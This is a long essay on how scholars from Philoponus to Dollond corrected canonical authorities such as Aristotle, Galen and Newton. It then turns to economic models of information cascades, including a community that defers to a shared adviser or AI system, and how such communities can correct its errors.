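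### Philoponus on falling weights

Philoponus openly contradicted Aristotle in his commentary on the *Physics*, which dates from 517. He rejected the rule that doubling a weight halves its time of fall, replying that anyone who drops two very unequal weights from the same height will see that their times hardly differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Philoponus* compares this to the experiment Galileo carried out centuries later.

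Philoponus also rejected Aristotle's account of why an arrow keeps flying. Aristotle believed a mover must touch whatever it moves, so he thought the air pushed the arrow after it left the string. Philoponus proposed that the bow gives the arrow a force, which runs out during the flight, and that the air only slows the arrow down. If so, Aristotle was also wrong to say that nothing could move through a vacuum.

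Philoponus had a reason for independence from Aristotle that his pagan colleagues lacked, because as a Christian he believed that God had created the world, while Aristotle had taught that it had no beginning. His colleagues resented his criticism, and their hostility may have driven him out of philosophy in the 530s. In what may be his last commentary on Aristotle, he sometimes breaks off and refers students to his other books, apparently because his real opinion no longer suited the classroom.

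### Buridan on thrown stones

Buridan took up the same problem in fourteenth-century Paris. His question, translated in *John Buridan and the Theory of Impetus*, is what moves a projectile after it leaves the hand. He gives Aristotle's view and then says that Aristotle "has not solved it well".

Aristotle had discussed two ways in which air might keep a projectile moving. The air might rush in to fill the space behind the projectile, or each portion of air might pass the push on to the next. Buridan answered with everyday examples. A spinning top and a smith's wheel keep turning without leaving any space behind them, and the wheel doesn't stop if someone shuts out the surrounding air with a cloth. A lance with a sharp back end flies as fast as a blunt one, although air could hardly push against a point. When men stop hauling a boat upstream, it keeps moving, but a sailor on deck feels air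 only from the front, and any straw on board bends backwards. Buridan also argued that if air carried projectiles, people could throw a feather farther than a stone.

Buridan concluded that the thrower gives the stone an *impetus*, which is greater the faster the stone moves and the more matter it contains. The resistance of the air and the stone's own weight gradually reduce this impetus. When a stone falls, its weight keeps adding impetus, so it speeds up. Buridan suggested that God might have given the heavens an impetus at the creation. Since nothing there resists it, they would still be turning, with no need for the spirits that philosophers believed moved them. He offered this only as a question for the theologians, and ended his discussion by saying that he would be delighted if someone found a more probable answer.

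Buridan replaced the air with a better mover, impetus, but kept Aristotle's principle that something must keep a moving body in motion. Under Newton's law, a body needs no such cause. Duhem was understandably excited, though, because impetus resembles what physicists now call momentum, the product of mass and speed.

It is also unclear how much Buridan tested. He may never have thrown a lance with two points, though anyone who travelled by river could check the straw. Grant described medieval natural philosophy as "empiricism without observation". Toth finds that in Buridan's questions on the vacuum, experience supplied some premises but played little part in the explanations.

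### Razi's defence of criticising the ancients

The Persian physician Razi put his criticisms of Galen in a separate book around 900. He evidently felt uneasy about criticizing Galen. In a passage that Holmlund (2012) quotes in *Rhazes*, Razi says he is opposing "the greatest of men", who has helped him more than anyone else.

Razi's reasons for doing it anyway were that everyone makes mistakes and that the sciences grow and become more exact over time. He expected someone to object that this would make modern scholars better than the ancients. He answered that it would do so only if the moderns improved on what the ancients left them.

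Al-Razi tried to meet that condition with evidence. According to the James Lind Library's *Qualifying and quantifying medical uncertainty in 10th century Baghdad*, he cited registers of hospital patients against Galen. In his *Shukuk ala Jalinus* ("Doubts about Galen"), he describes patients whom neither purging nor warming drugs had helped. He gave them enemas and sat them in warm sand up to the chest. Three recovered, but one developed dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid, sooner than patients who had no treatment. These are far too few cases to show that the treatment worked, but al-Razi reported his failure along with his successes, and other hospital physicians could compare his account with their own patients.

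He raised doubts but did not create a new system of medicine. The Qatar Digital Library's *Ibn al-Nafīs and Pulmonary Transit* includes him among the physicians who criticised medical practice but seldom challenged the principles of Galen's system.

### Ibn al-Nafis on blood and the lungs

Ibn al-Nafis challenged one of those principles in a commentary on the anatomy in Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*. He published it at the age of 29, according to West's *Ibn al-Nafis, the Pulmonary Circulation, and The Islamic Golden Age* (2017). He wrote that the wall between the heart's ventricles is solid, with neither a visible passage nor the invisible one that Galen had alleged. He concluded that blood must reach the left ventricle through the lungs. He thought the finest part of the blood filtered out of the vessel leading from the heart to the lungs, mixed with air, and entered the vessel leading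 back.

He appealed to anatomy and, according to the Qatar Digital Library, tried to check his claims by dissecting animals. But much of his argument was theoretical. He shared Galen's mistaken belief that the left ventricle made a fine spirit from blood and air, and he used it to refute another of Galen's mistakes, arguing that thick blood leaking through the wall would spoil the spirit.

In *Ibn al-Nafīs's Scientific Method*, Gutas is unimpressed. He objects that Ibn al-Nafis changed only a few elements of a system that remained wholly Galenic, and did so partly to defend the resurrection of the body. Gutas also insists on calling the discovery a "transit" of blood rather than a circulation. Ibn al-Nafis thought the body used up its blood and that only a small part of it went through the lungs.

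The historian Nahyan Fancy, whose book Gutas was reviewing, thinks the changes went deeper. Fancy (2013), in *Challenging the Galenic Theory of Pulse*, points out that Ibn al-Nafis also rejected Galen's explanation of the pulse. Galen thought a power in the artery walls made all the arteries expand together. Ibn al-Nafis attributed the pulse to the heartbeat and observed that arteries farther from the heart move at a different time from nearer ones.

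Fancy seems right that this was more than a small adjustment. The religious motive matters little, since it has no bearing on whether the wall is solid. Gutas's complaint about method is stronger. If Ibn al-Nafis did not explain how he knew the wall was solid, a follower of Galen had no strong reason to stop believing in the pores.

### Did anyone take up these ideas?

A discovery can remain in a commentary for centuries without changing what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sixteenth-century Aristotelians still said that air pushes projectiles, a thousand years after Philoponus rejected the idea and two centuries after Buridan did.

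Ibn al-Nafis is the usual example of a forgotten innovator. In the early 1920s a young Egyptian doctor, Muhyo al-Deen el Tatawi, came across his commentary in a Berlin library. Tatawi described it in an unpublished 1924 thesis, which existed in only five typed copies. Max Meyerhof, a historian of medicine in Cairo, saved the discovery from obscurity by translating the key passages. In *Between Air and Artery*, Leivaditis, Maniatopoulos and colleagues (2025) still write that Ibn al-Nafis's work had little immediate impact because Europeans hardly knew of it before the twentieth century.

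This account leaves out his Arabic readers. A scribe finished copying Ibn al-Nafīs's *Sharḥ tashrīḥ al-qānūn*, the commentary in question, in January 1439, about 150 years after the author's death. *In Ibn al-Nafis' Shadow* (Fancy 2025) draws on eight commentaries to argue that medical theory between 1200 and 1520 moved well beyond Galen and Avicenna. Later commentators debated Ibn al-Nafīs's theory of the pulse, but this does not show that they accepted it or changed their minds about the pores.

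Ibn al-Nafis's ideas may also have reached Europe. The Qatar Digital Library says that Renaissance anatomists read a Latin translation of a commentary on the *Canon* by Qutb al-Din al-Shirazi, one of the works it connects with the new physiology. West is more cautious, noting that a Latin translation of another book by Ibn al-Nafis appeared in 1547, but apparently without his account of how blood passes through the lungs, and that many historians believe Michael Servetus did not know of his work. Realdo Colombo's argument does not depend on Ibn al-Nafis, because Colombo had his own evidence. *The Heart Renaissance* reports that he found the vessel from the lungs full of blood, could not find the pores, and saw that the heart's valves stopped blood from flowing back.

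Another objection is that commentators repaired the canon when they should have replaced it. Gutas calls much of later Islamic thought "paraphilosophy", an activity that only simulates philosophy. Kaukua (2020) disputes this description in *Post-Classical Islamic Philosophy*. The word is too harsh for people who rejected arguments and built new ones. But repairs could help an old system survive. Buridan removed one of the weakest explanations in Aristotle's physics, which made the rest easier to keep teaching.

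In *Pulmonary Transit and Bodily Resurrection*, Fancy (2006) replies that historians should not judge Islamic science by how closely it anticipated Europe's Scientific Revolution. That is fair if the question is whether these scholars thought for themselves, but to understand how long people believed in pores in the heart, it is reasonable to ask whether the better account replaced the worse one.

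### What authority did and did not prevent

Despite deference to canonical authors, scholars noticed errors in Galen and Aristotle and wrote about them before the Renaissance. Philoponus, Razi, Ibn al-Nafis and Buridan all did so, and all but Razi did it in commentaries on the canonical books.

Even so, authority may have kept corrections from becoming the standard doctrine. Beginners learned Aristotle's view first and found Buridan's correction only when they reached the twelfth question on the eighth book of the *Physics*. A commentator who refuted one passage still had to go on to the next, and his students still needed to know the original for their examinations. A correction could therefore circulate for centuries as one more opinion about the text.

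The commentaries also make the three-part test harder to apply. They often show that contrary evidence was available, but a later writer who did not use it may have trusted the master, found the argument weak, or never seen the manuscript.

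## The Royal Society and the Republic of Letters

Ibn al-Nafis and Buridan each corrected a canonical author without displacing him. In the seventeenth century, European scholars built institutions that rewarded people for publishing such corrections. The best known, the Royal Society of London, began when twelve men met after a lecture by Christopher Wren in November 1660, and it received a royal charter in 1662. Its members, called Fellows, also belonged to the Republic of Letters, a loose network of scholars who exchanged letters, books and criticism across Europe.

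The Society's motto, *Nullius in verba*, comes from a line in which the Roman poet Horace says that he is not bound to swear by the words of any master. The National Museum of Australia explains that Horace is comparing himself to a retired gladiator whom nobody controls any longer. Dawes points out that popular books often mistranslate the motto as "nothing in words", which would be *nihil in verbis*.

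New Fellows had to sign a promise, as the Paris arts masters had sworn an oath in 1272. But the Fellows' promise committed them only to promote the good of the Society, attend meetings when they conveniently could and obey its statutes. It did not mention any author or doctrine.

### Rules for reporting an experiment

The Royal Society's statutes of 1663 made experiments the main business of its weekly meetings, and each Fellow paid a shilling a week towards their cost. If an experiment was hard to perform in front of the meeting, the Society was to appoint at least two "curators", where convenient, to carry it out together and write a joint report. If they disagreed about what they had seen, the report had to include the disagreement.

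The Royal Society required that in every report "the matter of fact shall be barely stated", without prefaces or rhetorical flourishes. A Fellow who wanted to suggest a cause had to do so separately. Readers could then reject an explanation and keep the observation, as Kepler had done when he used Tycho's records but rejected Tycho's belief that the Earth stood still.

Sprat, in *The History of the Royal Society* (1667), defended these practices against the older habit of disputation. He compared disputing to exercise, which keeps a body fit but cannot feed it, and said that only new observations could make knowledge grow. He would let the medieval philosophers go on ruling the universities' debates but would not accept them as "the great Oracles of all Wit". He also claimed that the Society demanded "a close, naked, natural way of speaking" from its members. Sprat was writing to win support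 for the Society, and his prose is full of similes, so his book is better evidence of what the Fellows admired than of how they wrote.

The Society's secretary began publishing a journal, *Philosophical Transactions*, in March 1665. A committee took over choosing the papers in 1752. In a notice reprinted in the journal's *Front Matter* for 1761, the committee said it chose papers for their importance, novelty or presentation, and did not vouch for their facts or reasoning. It added that the Society had a rule "never to give their opinion, as a body" on any subject. Even the thanks authors received at meetings were only a courtesy. Inventors had been telling the newspapers that the Society applauded their work, and the committee asked readers to ignore these claims.

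Publication involved little checking. According to the University of St Andrews' *What is the role of the Council of the Royal Society?*, the Society's committee voted on papers by secret ballot without officially discussing them, and began sending them to expert referees only in the nineteenth century.

### Shapin's objection

In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian Steven Shapin argues that the Society did not end deference. Most Fellows could not repeat most experiments, so they had to decide whose reports to believe. Shapin thinks they followed the conventions of polite society, in which a gentleman with his own income supposedly had no reason to lie and doubting his word was a serious insult. Robert Boyle, a rich and aristocratic Fellow, had technicians who did much of the work in his laboratory, but they had no such standing, and readers seldom learned their names.

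The Royal Society's records give Shapin some support. Its minutes for December 1660 show that the founders voted to let only barons and men of higher rank join without scrutiny. The statutes of 1663 required a ballot for barons too, but allowed it on the day they were proposed, while other candidates had to wait for a later meeting. These rules concern membership, however, and do not show that the Fellows believed whatever a baron reported.

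The case of Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper who made microscopes, supports both sides. When he reported seeing tiny animals in water, he sent signed statements from respectable townspeople who had also seen them, much as Shapin would predict. But the Society also had Robert Hooke, its curator of experiments, repeat the observation in 1677. It elected Leeuwenhoek a Fellow in 1680.

Shapin is surely right that the Fellows relied on trust, as any group of specialists must. But the witnesses they trusted, unlike Galen, were alive, so the Fellows could question them and ask them to repeat an experiment.

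### Reputation and exit

Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, describes how scholars in the Republic of Letters earned a reputation by persuading other scholars, and how rulers competed to employ those with the best reputations. In 1666 both Louis XIV and the king of Poland offered posts to Vincenzo Viviani, a former pupil of Galileo, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by making him court mathematician. Because credit for an idea went to whoever published it first, scholars had a reason to reveal their discoveries. Attacking accepted opinions was also a quick way to become known.

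A scholar silenced by one government could often publish under another. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the motion of the Earth, banned his *Dialogue* and confined him. His last book, *Two New Sciences*, appeared in 1638 at Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, while he remained in Italy. It set out his law of falling bodies, under which the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, and argued against Aristotle's rule that bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight. In the dedication, Galileo pretended to be surprised that the printers had got hold of his manuscript.

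Members of the Republic still deferred to famous names. Claude Clerselier, who edited Descartes's letters, admitted that he had written one of them himself and put Descartes's name on it to answer an opponent "with more authority" (Dobre 2011, *Early Cartesianism and the Journal des Sçavans, 1665–1671*). The *Journal des Sçavans*, a Paris periodical founded two months before the *Transactions*, promised to report the decisions of censors, but between 1665 and 1671 it never mentioned the condemnations of Descartes. Dobre concludes that its editors and readers were not generally hostile to Descartes, although caution could also explain the silence.

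### Mokyr's argument and its critics

Mokyr, an economic historian, argues that efforts to suppress new ideas failed in Europe because the continent was politically divided but intellectually united. Conservatives in different countries could not coordinate. The Jesuits, for example, wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy but could not do so north of the Alps.

Political division makes a book harder to suppress. Suppose ten governments decide independently whether to ban a book, and each has a 90% chance of banning it. The chance that all ten will ban it is only about 35%, whereas a single government ruling the same territory would have a 90% chance of banning it everywhere. Catholic governments often followed Rome, so their decisions were not independent, and the religious split probably mattered as much as the number of states. A free press in one country also helps only if people elsewhere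 can obtain the book and read it. Mokyr's argument therefore depends on the Republic of Letters, whose members shared Latin and a postal network.

Vries (2017, *A Market for Ideas?*) accepts that Europe had a market for ideas but doubts that it explains the Industrial Revolution, which came decades later and depended heavily on craftsmen, many of whom had no link to the Enlightenment. This is a strong objection to Mokyr's account of economic growth, but it hardly affects his account of censorship.

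Pincus (2020), in *Symposium*, questions how open the exchange of knowledge was. In the archives of Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands, he repeatedly finds evidence of spending on industrial spying and on luring skilled people abroad, which would have been unnecessary if useful knowledge had circulated freely. He also thinks Mokyr neglects the state. Governments censored some ideas, but they also did a great deal to spread ideas by building the postal services, whose traffic grew more than a hundredfold.

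The timing is another difficulty for Mokyr's argument, because Europe had already been divided for centuries. Toulouse advertised lectures on books "forbidden at Paris" in 1229, yet Aristotle and Galen kept their authority for another three centuries or more. Mokyr can answer that division was not enough until ocean voyages and new instruments had discredited the ancients. Scholars also did not always need a divided continent to correct a canon. Yan Ruoqu and his successors exposed the forged chapters of the *Documents* within a single empire, although they could not get the chapters removed from the examinations.

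The market for ideas could reward novelty that brought little improvement. Mokyr concedes that Paracelsus's followers, who rejected Galen, probably did not treat patients much better than Galen's followers had.

### Newton and the coloured fringes

By the early eighteenth century the Royal Society had its own canonical author, Isaac Newton, who was its president from 1703 until he died in 1727. One of his mistakes is a test of the Society's rules.

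A glass lens bends blue light more than red, so the colours focus at different distances, and a telescope shows coloured fringes around bright objects. Newton reported in his *Opticks* (1704) that he had passed light through water and glass that bent it in opposite directions. The light, he wrote, was white when it came out parallel to its original path but had coloured edges when it came out at an angle.

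These results imply Newton's general rule that (*m* − *M*)/(*m* − 1) is the same for every material. Here *m* is the material's refractive index for average light, which measures how strongly the material bends it, and *M* is its index for red light. Under this rule, the spread of the colours is always proportional to the bending, so a second lens that cancelled the spread would also cancel the bending, and the combination would not focus light. Newton therefore built a telescope with a mirror.

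Newton had already dismissed one sign of a possible error in the 1670s. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, recounts that a critic named Lucas, in Liège, repeated Newton's prism experiment but never got a spectrum more than three and a half times as long as it was broad. Newton insisted that the length should be five times the breadth. Different kinds of glass spread colours by different amounts, so both men may have measured correctly.

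In 1747 Leonhard Euler, a mathematician at the Berlin Academy, published a design for a colour-free lens made of two pieces of glass with water between them. He replaced Newton's rule with his own, in which log *M*/log *m* is the same for every material. John Dollond, a London optician, objected in March 1752, in correspondence printed in *Letters relating to a Theorem of Mr. Euler*, by Short, Dollond and Euler. Dollond found no mistake in Euler's algebra but said that neither reason nor experiment supported the new rule. He thought it "somewhat strange" that anyone should attempt what Newton had long ago proved impossible. He quoted Newton's experiment but did not report repeating it.

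James Short, a telescope maker and Fellow, asked the Society to hold back Dollond's criticism until Euler had time to answer. Euler replied in June 1752 that his rule and Newton's gave nearly the same values, so Newton's experiments could not show which was correct. He derived his rule by imagining light passing through a series of materials, each bending it by the same ratio as the last. His favourite argument was that the human eye contains several fluids and shows no coloured fringes, so the Creator must have combined the fluids to prevent the fringes. Euler was right that a colour-free lens was possible, but one of his reasons was wrong, because the eye does spread colours and people don't notice.

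Samuel Klingenstierna, a Swedish mathematician, found a better argument in 1754. He showed by geometry that Newton's rule could not hold for prisms of every angle, because the same water would then have to spread colours by different amounts depending on the prism's shape. The Linda Hall Library says that he sent his results to Dollond in 1755. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica's eighth edition, this demonstration finally made Dollond turn to experiment.

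Dollond described his experiments in *An Account of Some Experiments concerning the Different Refrangibility of Light*, by Short and Dollond, which the Society heard on 8 June 1758. Early in 1757 he had placed a glass prism in a wedge-shaped vessel of water, so that the glass and the water bent light in opposite directions. He adjusted the vessel's angle until an object seen through both looked neither raised nor lowered. By Newton's rule, the object should have kept its natural colour, but it had strong coloured fringes. For the same amount of bending, the glass spread the colours almost twice as much as the water.

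The table applies each rule to water, using Euler's refractive indices of 1.55 for average light in glass, 1.54 for red light in glass, and 1.333 for average light in water.

| Basis | Difference between average and red light in water |
|---|---|
| Newton's rule | 0.0061 |
| Euler's rule | 0.0057 |
| Dollond's experiment | slightly over 0.0030 |

Euler's rule was therefore almost as wrong as Newton's. Only a measurement could show how much each material spread the colours.

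Dollond's first colour-free lenses, of glass and water, needed such steep curves that they blurred the image. Later in 1757 he compared different kinds of glass and found that when a wedge of flint glass and one of crown glass spread the colours equally, the flint bent the light only about two-thirds as much. A convex crown lens and a concave flint lens could therefore cancel each other's colours and still bring light to a focus. For example, a convex lens with a focal length of 10 inches and a concave one of 15 inches together have a focal length of 30 inches, since 1/10 − 1/15 = 1/30. The Society gave Dollond its Copley Medal in 1758. Whewell reports that Euler, who had insisted that such a lens was possible, doubted Dollond's experiments until the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut assured him they were correct.

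### Which rules helped

In his letter of 1752, Dollond, a capable man, deferred to Newton on a question he could have tested with a prism and some water. Despite the Society's motto, apparently no Fellow published such a test in the half-century after the *Opticks*. The rule about paired curators made no difference either, because nobody asked curators to check Newton's result.

Describing experiments in detail helped much more. Newton had explained his procedure clearly enough for Dollond to see that his own experiment was the same. Because the Society kept facts apart from conjectures, Dollond could also report the opposite result without saying why Newton had gone wrong. He declined to guess, and offered to show his apparatus to anyone who properly asked. Vesalius, by contrast, had held back his doubts about the pores in the heart partly because he had no new theory to offer.

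Correspondence across borders was probably decisive, since the challenges to Newton's rule came from Berlin and Sweden. Short also waited for Euler's answer, so the *Transactions* printed both sides together, a courtesy that no statute required.

The Society's refusal to give opinions had mixed effects. Because it had never officially endorsed Newton's rule, it could publish Dollond's paper without reversing itself. But the policy also left nobody responsible for finding out whether the rule was true, and awarding Dollond a medal was hard to distinguish from giving an opinion.

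Shapin's objection partly fits this case. Dollond was not yet a Fellow in 1758, and his paper came with a letter from Short vouching for the telescopes. But anyone who looked through one could see for themselves that the fringes had gone.

These practices could not help when a discoverer kept quiet. According to Florida State University, Chester Moor Hall, an English amateur, had designed a colour-free lens in the 1730s. He ordered its two parts from different workshops to keep the design secret, but both subcontracted the work to George Bass, who is said to have told Dollond about it in the 1750s. Dollond's paper mentions neither Hall nor Klingenstierna, and he had a patent to protect, so his account of the discovery may be incomplete. Hall never published his design. When Dollond wrote in 1752 that Newton had proved such a lens impossible, one had existed in England for more than a decade.

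## Mathematical models of deference and their laboratory tests

John Dollond had a sensible reason to dismiss the colour-free lens in 1752, since Newton was right about optics far more often than his critics. In 1992 two economics papers showed that when everyone in a community reasons this way, careful, honest people can settle on a mistake even when their combined evidence is more than enough to avoid it.

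### Two models from 1992

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer her tip from her choice. It cancels his own, so he relies on the 51% chance and goes to A too.

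The second person would have gone to A whichever tip he had, so the third learns nothing from his choice and faces the same decision he did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed his own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after her. But A was the best choice for him, and he had no reason to consider the effect on others. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

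*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a model in which the chance of a mistake is easy to calculate. People decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a medical treatment, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person sees all the earlier decisions but only their own private signal. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

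Suppose that the treatment is good and that each signal is right two-thirds of the time. The first two people can then receive four combinations of signals:

| First signal | Second signal | Chance | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4/9 | Both adopt |
| Right | Wrong | 2/9 | First adopts, second tosses a coin |
| Wrong | Right | 2/9 | First rejects, second tosses a coin |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1/9 | Both reject |

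Half of the cases in each middle row end in agreement. The chance that both adopt is therefore 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and the chance that both reject is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. They disagree in the remaining 2/9 of cases.

If the third person sees two adoptions, the odds that the treatment is good are 5 to 2. An unfavourable signal of her own halves these odds to 5 to 4, which still favours adopting. She therefore adopts whatever her signal is, and so does everyone after her, in what is called an information cascade. Two rejections start a cascade in the other direction. If the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that ten people decide without a cascade starting is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,850.

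Two of every seven cascades are wrong, an error rate of about 29%. Someone who ignored everybody else would be wrong 33% of the time, so seeing earlier decisions hardly helps, however many there are. If 101 people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about three times in 10,000.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that undecided people flip a coin. If they followed their own signals instead, the first two people would both be right in 4/9 of cases and both be wrong in 1/9, so one cascade in five would be wrong. That is still hundreds of times the error rate of the pooled signals.

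### An adviser whom everyone consults

Bikhchandani and his co-authors also found that, in their model, if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies that decision. Later people do better if the first person is slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person then uses their own signal. Consistent with this result, a rule in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, had junior judges give their opinions before senior ones in capital cases.

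Now suppose that everyone can consult the same adviser before deciding, such as a standard commentary or an AI system. The adviser gives everyone the same answer and is right 90% of the time, while private signals are still right two-thirds of the time. The odds that its answer is right are therefore 9 to 1. A conflicting private signal halves those odds to 9 to 2, which still leaves the adviser with an 82% chance of being right. So everyone follows the adviser, starting with the first person.

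*Steering the Herd*, a 2025 paper on controlling social learning, gives the general condition for a person's choice to reveal their private signal. If signals have accuracy *q*, the community's shared probability must lie between 1 − *q* and *q*. Here that range is from 1/3 to 2/3. The adviser moves the shared probability to 90% or 10% before anyone has chosen, so no choice reveals a signal and later people learn nothing from earlier choices. The community will get about 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and nobody can tell which ones from what people chose.

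| How people decide | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Each person uses only their own signal | 33% |
| Each person sees earlier decisions (no adviser) | 29% |
| Everyone follows the adviser | 10% |
| 101 people pool their signals | 0.03% |
| 101 people pool their signals and count the adviser's answer | 0.02% |

Following the adviser works better than copying other people or deciding alone, but worse than pooling. Pooling works slightly better with the adviser than without it.

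*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the further difficulty of an adviser that learns from the people it advises. Each person starts with one private signal, then repeatedly averages their opinion with those of people they know. An AI system trains on everyone's current opinions, and people give its output some weight in the next round. If the system retrains quickly, it mostly learns opinions that it has already influenced.

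Acemoglu and colleagues compare the final consensus with the simple average of everyone's first signals. They prove that some training weights reliably improve the consensus across a range of social networks when retraining is slow enough, but essentially none do when it is fast enough. Separate systems for different topics or communities reliably improve the consensus, and replacing them with one system for everybody makes people less accurate on at least one topic. Because no new evidence arrives after the first round, the model covers only how well a community combines what its members already know.

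### What would let people correct the adviser

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of work on such models. It concludes that people who watch one another can combine their information efficiently, but can also make inaccurate decisions or stop learning altogether. The result depends on what people can see and say, so the model's assumptions about both affect whether the adviser's 10% error persists.

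One assumption is that people never report their signals. If they did, anyone could count the signals for and against the adviser. Each contrary signal halves the odds that the adviser is right, so contrary signals must outnumber supporting ones by four to turn odds of 9 to 1 in favour into 16 to 9 against. When the adviser is wrong, this takes 12 reports on average. People could keep following the adviser in the meantime, as long as they reported their own signals.

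The model also lets people choose only between two options, which hides how confident they are. If the first person had to state the probability that the adviser was right, she would say 95% if her signal agreed with the adviser and 82% if it disagreed. The second person could then infer her signal from her answer, even though both answers favor the adviser. A medieval master who upheld Aristotle but recorded an objection as unanswered gave his students similar information.

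The strength of private signals matters too. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen, in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (2000), identified the condition under which people who see only each other's choices eventually settle on the right answer. However confident the community has become, there must be some chance that the next person has evidence strong enough to overturn its view. Formally, let *b* be the probability that a person would assign to a given answer on private evidence alone. For every ε above zero, some people must have *b* below ε and others above 1 − ε. Signals that are always right two-thirds of the time fail this condition, because *b* can only be 1/3 or 2/3.

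Suppose instead that each person's evidence is a number *s* between 0 and 1, with probability density 2*s* if the adviser is right and 2 − 2*s* if it is wrong. Low values of *s* then count strongly against the adviser. The first person rejects its answer if (2 − 2*s*)/(2*s*) is more than 9, or equivalently if *s* is below 0.1. The chance of this is 1% if the adviser is right and 19% if it is wrong. A single dissenter therefore turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the adviser into 19 to 9 against.

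This condition guarantees success only in the long run. Very strong evidence may be so rare that a community waits centuries for it, and historians cannot tell such a community from one where such evidence could never appear. Harvey's calculation of how much blood the heart moves is one of the best examples of such evidence, and it came more than 1,400 years after Galen.

Weak signals can be enough if some people decide without consulting the adviser. Suppose that one person in 20 does this and that everyone knows who they are. When the adviser is wrong, it takes an average of nine independent people, or about 180 people in all, for the independent choices against the adviser to outnumber those for it by three. The odds that the adviser is right are then only 9 to 8, so the next ordinary person uses their own signal again. The independent people are wrong a third of the time instead of a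 tenth, but a community may need very few of them. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh, Lobel and Ozdaglar (2011) proved that the others can still learn the truth as independent people become ever rarer, provided that they do not disappear too fast.

The models so far assume that people get their signals without effort. In reality someone has to dissect a body or measure where Mars is, and a weak signal that could never change a person's decision is not worth even a little effort. This may help explain why medieval astronomers so seldom compared their tables with the sky.

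Even when a test would be decisive, individuals have too little reason to carry it out. If an adviser is wrong 10% of the time, the person who does the test gains, on average, a tenth of the value of a right answer. If 1,000 people will use the result, together they gain the value of 100 right answers. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) analyses people who receive a free signal and then decide whether to pay for a test. In the adviser example, a person whose signal agrees with the adviser sees a 5% chance that the adviser is wrong, while one whose signal disagrees sees an 18% chance. If the test costs a tenth of the value of a right answer, only the second person will pay for it, so other people can learn something from the decision to test.

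### Why simple cascades should not last for centuries

A cascade rests on very little evidence, however many people have joined it. In the example without an adviser, the odds that the treatment is good are still only 5 to 2 when the millionth person adopts it. Suppose a public report then suggests the treatment is bad. If such reports are right more than about 56% of the time, a person whose own signal is also unfavourable will reject the treatment, and decisions will start revealing signals again. A report less reliable than one person's private signal can therefore break the cascade.

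Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public evidence helps. When signals are right 75% of the time, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81% without public evidence. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises that chance to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. The researchers also suggest that cascades help explain medical fashions such as routine tonsillectomy, which doctors adopted without controlled studies. In 1938, the tonsillectomy rate was half the national average in some regions of England and three times the average in others, apparently because local medical opinion differed.

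A trusted adviser makes agreement harder to break. In the earlier example, a contrary report would have to be right more than about 82% of the time before anyone used their own signal. Even so, under the basic model, one good public experiment should be enough to break the agreement. Berengario printed his evidence against the net under the brain in 1521, but professors went on describing it. The model can't explain this, so errors that last for centuries must have some cause besides rational copying.

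Penalties for dissent may also keep an error in place. Let *v* be the value of being right and *k* the penalty for dissent. Someone who thinks the dissenting view has probability *b* of being right gains by dissenting only if (2*b* − 1)*v* is greater than *k*. At 80% confidence, a penalty of 0.6*v* is enough to keep them quiet. If the penalty is as large as *v*, even someone who is certain gains nothing by speaking. Smith and Sørensen's condition then doesn't help, because even strong evidence no longer changes what people choose publicly. In 1624 the Parlement of Paris threatened death for teaching against the approved authors, a penalty that would have outweighed the value of being right in almost any argument about matter.

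Filtered evidence can have the same effect without any threat. Suppose 100 anatomists each look for the net, each search gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, and those who don't find it blame themselves and say nothing. Readers will see about 33 reports that the net exists and none that it doesn't. They could correct for this if they knew about the other 67 searches, but Vesalius's students couldn't know what he had failed to find.

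Teaching matters because it reaches people before they have any evidence of their own. Students who have spent years studying Aristotle are likely to use his ideas to interpret what they later see, so their observations add little to what their teachers already believed.

Readers may also count the same evidence many times. Ten commentators who repeat one another provide little more evidence than the first. But a reader who treats each as independent and right two-thirds of the time will calculate odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, that they are right. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin showed in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) that people who make this mistake can become almost certain of a false view. Their agreement gets harder to break as it grows, unlike agreement in a rational cascade. This model fits the long lists of authorities in legal writing better than the 1992 models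 do.

### When less communication helps

In the 1992 models, people never find out whether their choices worked. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, models scientists who do. They choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better. Each scientist runs a series of trials with whichever method seems better and shares the results with certain colleagues. Everyone then updates their opinion and chooses again.

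Suppose the new method is better, but its first trials go badly by chance. If all the scientists see all the results, they may all return to the old method. Nobody then produces more evidence about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. If the scientists are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some will miss the unlucky results and keep testing. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections reached the truth more often, although they took longer to agree.

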